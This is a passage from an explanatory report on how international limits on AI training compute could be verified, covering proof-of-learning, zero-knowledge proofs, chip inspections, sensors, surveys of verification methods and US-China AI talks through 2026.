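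Jia and colleagues wanted to catch people who claim to have done training that they did not do. A state that breaks a limit on computing has the opposite motive, to hide training that it did. The check on the starting weights helps if a laboratory splits a forbidden training run into two permitted ones, as in the earlier example. The second run starts from weights that are no longer random, so the laboratory would have to produce the record of the first. The check could tell ResNet-20's weights from random ones after an average of only seven training steps. But it cannot reveal a separate training run that the laboratory never declared.

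Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found that such proofs could be forged.

### What the methods cost in 2025 and 2026

Proofs of inference have become much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by the time they take per weight and per token, a token being a word or part of a word. It puts zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), its own method at 0.48 to 0.75, and another 2026 system, FlashProve, at 0.56. At these rates, a proof covering 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights would take roughly this long:

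| System | Time for the proof | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 16 minutes | Yes |
| Sable | 15 to 24 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 18 seconds | Yes |

The systems ran on different chips, so some of the improvement comes from better hardware. FlashProve's rate is also for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, and the rate includes only those weights. Even so, the improvement since 2022 is large. Kang and colleagues needed 163 seconds to prove that a network with fewer than 2 million weights had been run on one small picture.

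Proving is still much slower than running the model. FlashProve used an H100, which can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chip achieves 40 per cent of that and needs two operations per weight and token, running the model takes about 0.005 picoseconds per weight and token, so the proof takes about 110 times as long. An inspector could realistically ask for proofs of a small sample of a model's answers, but proving all of them would take about 110 times as many chips as running the service.

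Some published times are also projections rather than measurements. *NanoZK* (2026) divides a language model into layers and proves each layer separately, with each proof under 4 kilobytes. Its proving time of about two minutes for a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is an estimate for 12 graphics processors working in parallel.

Much of this work is still aimed mainly at commercial customers. For example, *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents its faster proofs for image networks as a way to make machine learning services more trustworthy.

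Training remains much harder to prove. General-purpose proof systems cannot handle a whole training run without major optimisation, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). It cites VeriML, which took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second calculation on a small network. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, which saved the verifier only 0.3 seconds compared with repeating the calculation.

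Newer systems can prove parts of the training of much larger models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model for a new purpose. It reports proving times of 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a single A100. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a 512-token sample from the training of a 13-billion-weight model. That time was calculated by adding up results from separate tests of each operation, rather than measured in a complete training run. Committing to the weights takes about another half hour.

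Training such a model on a trillion tokens would use about 2 billion samples of 512 tokens. At 130.6 seconds per sample, one machine would need about 8,000 years to prove them all, not counting the time for commitments. Inspectors would therefore have to check only a few parts of the run, as Jia and colleagues did, but they could do this without seeing the weights. The developer would still have to reveal its training method, which many companies treat as a trade secret, because these proofs show that the developer followed a publicly known procedure.

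## Which early ideas entered compute governance after 2022

Repeating parts of a declared training run can show that a laboratory described that run truthfully, but not that it declared every run. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, designed a system to check both in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The title refers to a language model that Google's DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit's design combines proof-of-learning with hashes, chip inspections and a register of chip owners.

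### How the system would work

1. Chip factories report every AI chip they make, and an international directory records who owns each one.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses its work and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it.
3. For every training run, the developer keeps a record of the data, the settings and the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors hashes of this record.
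4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to the same weights. Computers in a data centre that both sides trust, with no outside connection, repeat parts of the training to test the record.
6. The same computers check whether the run obeyed the rules, for example on its size or the model's test scores. The inspectors see only the results.

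Chips have to save their weights at random times, because developers who knew the times in advance could briefly load harmless weights instead. A large model is spread over many chips, each holding millions or billions of the model's weights. Two different training runs would almost never produce the same values, so the weights saved from a single chip can reveal the whole run.

Proof-of-learning was not strong enough to verify compliance with an agreement. Jia and colleagues wanted to catch impostors, who would gain nothing from a forgery that took more compute than the training itself. The violator Shavit considered has done the training, knows the true record and might be willing to use twice the compute to hide it. He left this problem unsolved but suggested some partial defences. For example, developers could commit to their data and settings before training starts, and inspectors could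 keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

### How many chips to inspect

If 1 per cent of a state's chips hold evidence of a violation, a randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of holding no evidence. The chance that 300 such chips all hold no evidence is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so checking 300 chips has about a 95 per cent chance of finding evidence.

Inspectors need 300 checks for a stock of any size, as long as 1 per cent of the chips are involved in the violation. But a violation that takes 1,000 chips involves 1 per cent of a stock of 100,000 and only 0.01 per cent of a stock of 10 million, for which inspectors would need about 30,000 checks.

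Shavit also allowed for chips that took part in a violation but saved no weights. One of his cases is a run of 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100s:

- At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days. Over a year, that is 314 chips working full time, or about 0.31 per cent of the stock.
- Each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average. The chance that it does so at least once in 30 days is 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 95 per cent.
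- A random check therefore finds evidence about 0.3 per cent of the time, and about 770 checks a year give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips:

| Size of the run (operations) | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
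| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

Several companies could each lend a few chips to a forbidden run, so that no single audit would find much. Shavit proposed sampling all the world's chips as if they had one owner. He calculated that catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 232,000 checks a year if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

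These figures cover only training runs of at least twice the legal limit, because weights saved before a run passes the limit don't show a violation. Detection may also come as late as 30 days after training ends, by which time someone may already have copied the model. Inspectors could respond by looking for runs well below the limit, but this would require more checks.

A bigger gap is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to distinguish that work from AI training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips they let inspectors monitor.

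### The surveys of 2024 and 2025

Later surveys placed chip inspections among many other tools. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorted ten methods by how much cooperation they need. On their own, states can study satellite images, electricity use, customs data and payments, and reward informants. Visits to data centres, chip factories and developers need the host's permission. Chips that report where they are or how they are used require an agreement about how manufacturers build them.

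Wasil and colleagues also listed ways to evade the unilateral methods. A state could put a data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power station. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the output of a 1,000-megawatt station.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few factories make the chips and developers were learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Future chips might also allow remote location checks by answering signals from servers at known locations. If the round trip through optical fibre takes 10 milliseconds, for example, the chip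 cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server.

They also described "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s, or 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors confirm the use of 7 million. The run of 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in Shavit's example takes about 2.75 million chip-hours, so the missing 200,000 are far too few. But if the same gap appeared every month, the unexplained hours would be enough after 14 months, so the accounts have to cover years.

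Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead author had written the 2023 nuclear study, described six "layers" of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, electricity use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They call the layers largely independent. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six together would have about a 98 per cent chance of catching it. That figure would be lower if one trick could defeat several layers. For instance, chips that inspectors didn't know about would carry neither sensors nor interception devices.

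The surveys seem to disagree about how soon verification could start. Scher and Thiergart thought states could probably verify many agreements even if the agreements were needed very soon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded in 2025 that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort.

Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart assumed strong political will and argued that physical access could often make up for missing technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use the data centres. States would then need purpose-built hardware and a jointly verified data centre before they could check anything without exposing secrets.

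However, the four surveys have overlapping authors, so they are not four independent opinions. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report on checking developers' claims, co-wrote both 2025 surveys, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford one.

### Which ideas survived

Shared authors and citations show that some early ideas directly influenced later ones. In other cases, the later design only resembles an earlier one, and its inventors may have reached it independently.

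| Early idea | Later form | What changed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed records of attacks or of a weapon's software | Hashes of model weights saved by AI chips | The records cover training in data centres instead of weapons | Shavit built on Jia and colleagues. He cited Mittelsteadt only as a general work on AI arms control, and did not cite Gubrud and Altmann |
| Counting and inspecting chips | Random checks of serial numbers, logs and tampering | Inspectors learn what a chip did as well as where it is | Documented: Shavit cited Hwang and Baker, and thanked Brundage |
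| Monitoring a weapon's radio emissions | Sensors that measure the power or current that AI chips use | Inspectors compare the signal with declared work instead of looking for any change | Mostly resemblance |
| Managed access | A trusted data centre that examines secret records | A computer sees the secrets, so inspectors do not have to | Resemblance: Shavit compared it to the US Census Bureau's secure research centres |
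| Secure enclaves | Protected computing on AI chips, and sealed devices beside them | AI chips now have such features, and designers try to protect them from their owners | Documented: Brundage co-wrote the 2020 report and both 2025 surveys |
| Declarations of weapons and sites | Declarations of computing work and chip ownership | Inspectors can repeat part of what a state declares | Documented: Shavit cited Baker's nuclear study, and Baker led one of the 2025 surveys |

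Joy had hoped that scientists would report violations, and this idea also reappeared after 2022, but without the oath he proposed. Wasil and colleagues want governments to protect and pay informants. They cite three people who shared $83 million after exposing the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

### What was left behind

Work on compute governance after 2022 uses neither the glass boxes nor the search for AI chips inside drones. Zero-knowledge proofs also became less prominent. Shavit considered cryptographic methods too inefficient for the largest training runs and relied instead on physical inspections and on repeating parts of the training.

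Attention moved from weapons to data centres partly because, by 2023, people increasingly worried about general-purpose models that might, for example, find and exploit security flaws by themselves. Training these models took thousands of chips. Rules on data centres are also easier to verify, because a data centre stays in one place and inspectors can attach equipment to it without learning how a weapon works, such as how a drone finds its targets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rated the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after five more years of work.

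This choice leaves the original problem unsolved. Shavit acknowledged that his system could not stop anyone from training a small vision model for terrorist drones. Preventing this through hardware would mean monitoring people's own computers, which he thought ethically unacceptable.

### What existed by December 2026

Inspections need the least new technology of all these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them "currently deployable", but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes an auditing scheme by Brundage and others whose strictest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and a search for active deception. Brundage and his co-authors call their highest levels of assurance "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

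Some security features that could help inspectors are already common in AI chips, because customers want protection from hackers. But Shavit noted that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat these features, so the inspectors in his proposal would look for damage.

Researchers are now testing sensors in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) examines whether the current supplied to AI chips matches the work their owner declares. It cites recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips in which someone hid periods of training among periods of ordinary use. This is a more realistic test than recognising training that no one has hidden, but a state would try harder to deceive the sensors, perhaps by adding useless calculations. Scher and Thiergart had expected such deception to make it difficult to classify workloads by power use.

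Devices that monitor a data centre's traffic are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one that would hash and time-stamp everything entering or leaving the data centre. The owner would later have to show that the declared work accounts for all of this traffic. The method is similar to Gubrud and Altmann's, but applied to a whole building. It would show that the list of declared work is complete, but not that the work was legal.

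Baker and colleagues list many unsolved problems. Researchers still need a way to detect data or code designed to fool a partial repetition of training, enclosures that reveal tampering, and small data centres that rival states both trust. Baker and colleagues expect that, until there is substantial progress, states could probably get round the chip features, interception devices and sensors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, although their effectiveness is hard to predict.

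Nobody appears to have tested a complete verification system between rival governments. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and other American, Chinese and European researchers, still said the mechanisms varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

### What states have agreed

No public agreement between the United States and China includes a way to check limits on AI. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not provide for inspections. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with talks about other military uses of AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its members to report on how they have carried it out, but does not create an inspectorate for data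 centres.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments about exchanging views and opening a channel for reporting AI incidents, neither of which mentions verification.

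US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The exchange could help inspectors later, because they would need tests that both countries accept.

The incident channel resembles a declaration without an inspection. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would also have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A foreign hospital may notice an AI system breaking into its computers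 even if nobody reports it, but a secret training run has no victim to notice it.

Later that month, Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, the two countries have no shared definition of a "major" operation, and verifying compliance would raise the same question as in 2013 about whether a person really decided.

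Calls to slow AI development have increased interest in verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo argues that verification would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Amodo has a stake in the subject because it provides chips fitted with sensors for security research.

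Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to training. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explained that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that Chinese rules give no outside evaluator such a continuing role. Even if the United States and China both adopted evaluators, each government would need a reason to believe the other's reports. That might require foreign evaluators, or records that foreigners could check.

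The political outlook for verification is not encouraging. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that concerns about access and verification could undermine the talks. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Shavit had hoped that verifying how Chinese buyers used their chips would let the United States relax its export controls, but the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November 2026.

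### Current objections

Better training methods would increase the number of chips that inspectors have to check, as Baker estimated in 2023. Shavit replied that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest training runs, which remain easy to find.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative assumed from the start that methods would improve quickly and that training would work well across many small sites, so its proposals cover small data centres too. This handles both developments better than covering only large data centres, but inspectors would have to enter many more buildings, where they might learn more unrelated secrets.

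A limit on training also doesn't restrict the computing used to run a finished model, and a state running a million copies of a legal model could gain a large advantage. The chips Shavit proposed could save weights during use as well, so inspectors could at least identify which model was running. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping models inside their data centres and monitoring those sites closely, but this fails once a single copy gets out.

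Some tools become less useful if using models matters as much as training them. Scher and Thiergart, for example, consider it promising to restrict the flow of data between groups of perhaps 128 chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge files, while answers to users are short pieces of text. At 1 megabyte a second, sending one update for a model with 100 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, would take more than two days. The restriction would make training across groups very slow but leave ordinary use unaffected, so it could not enforce a limit on use. Developers may also learn to train with fewer or smaller exchanges.

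Undeclared sites remain the hardest problem. A complete chip directory would show that chips were missing even if nobody could find them. In practice, though, a directory could omit many older chips and any that China makes for itself without reporting them. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry.

People may then be the best source of evidence. If 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has a 1 per cent chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one will inform that year is about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. A state can reduce this risk by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and it may need fewer staff as AI does more of the work.
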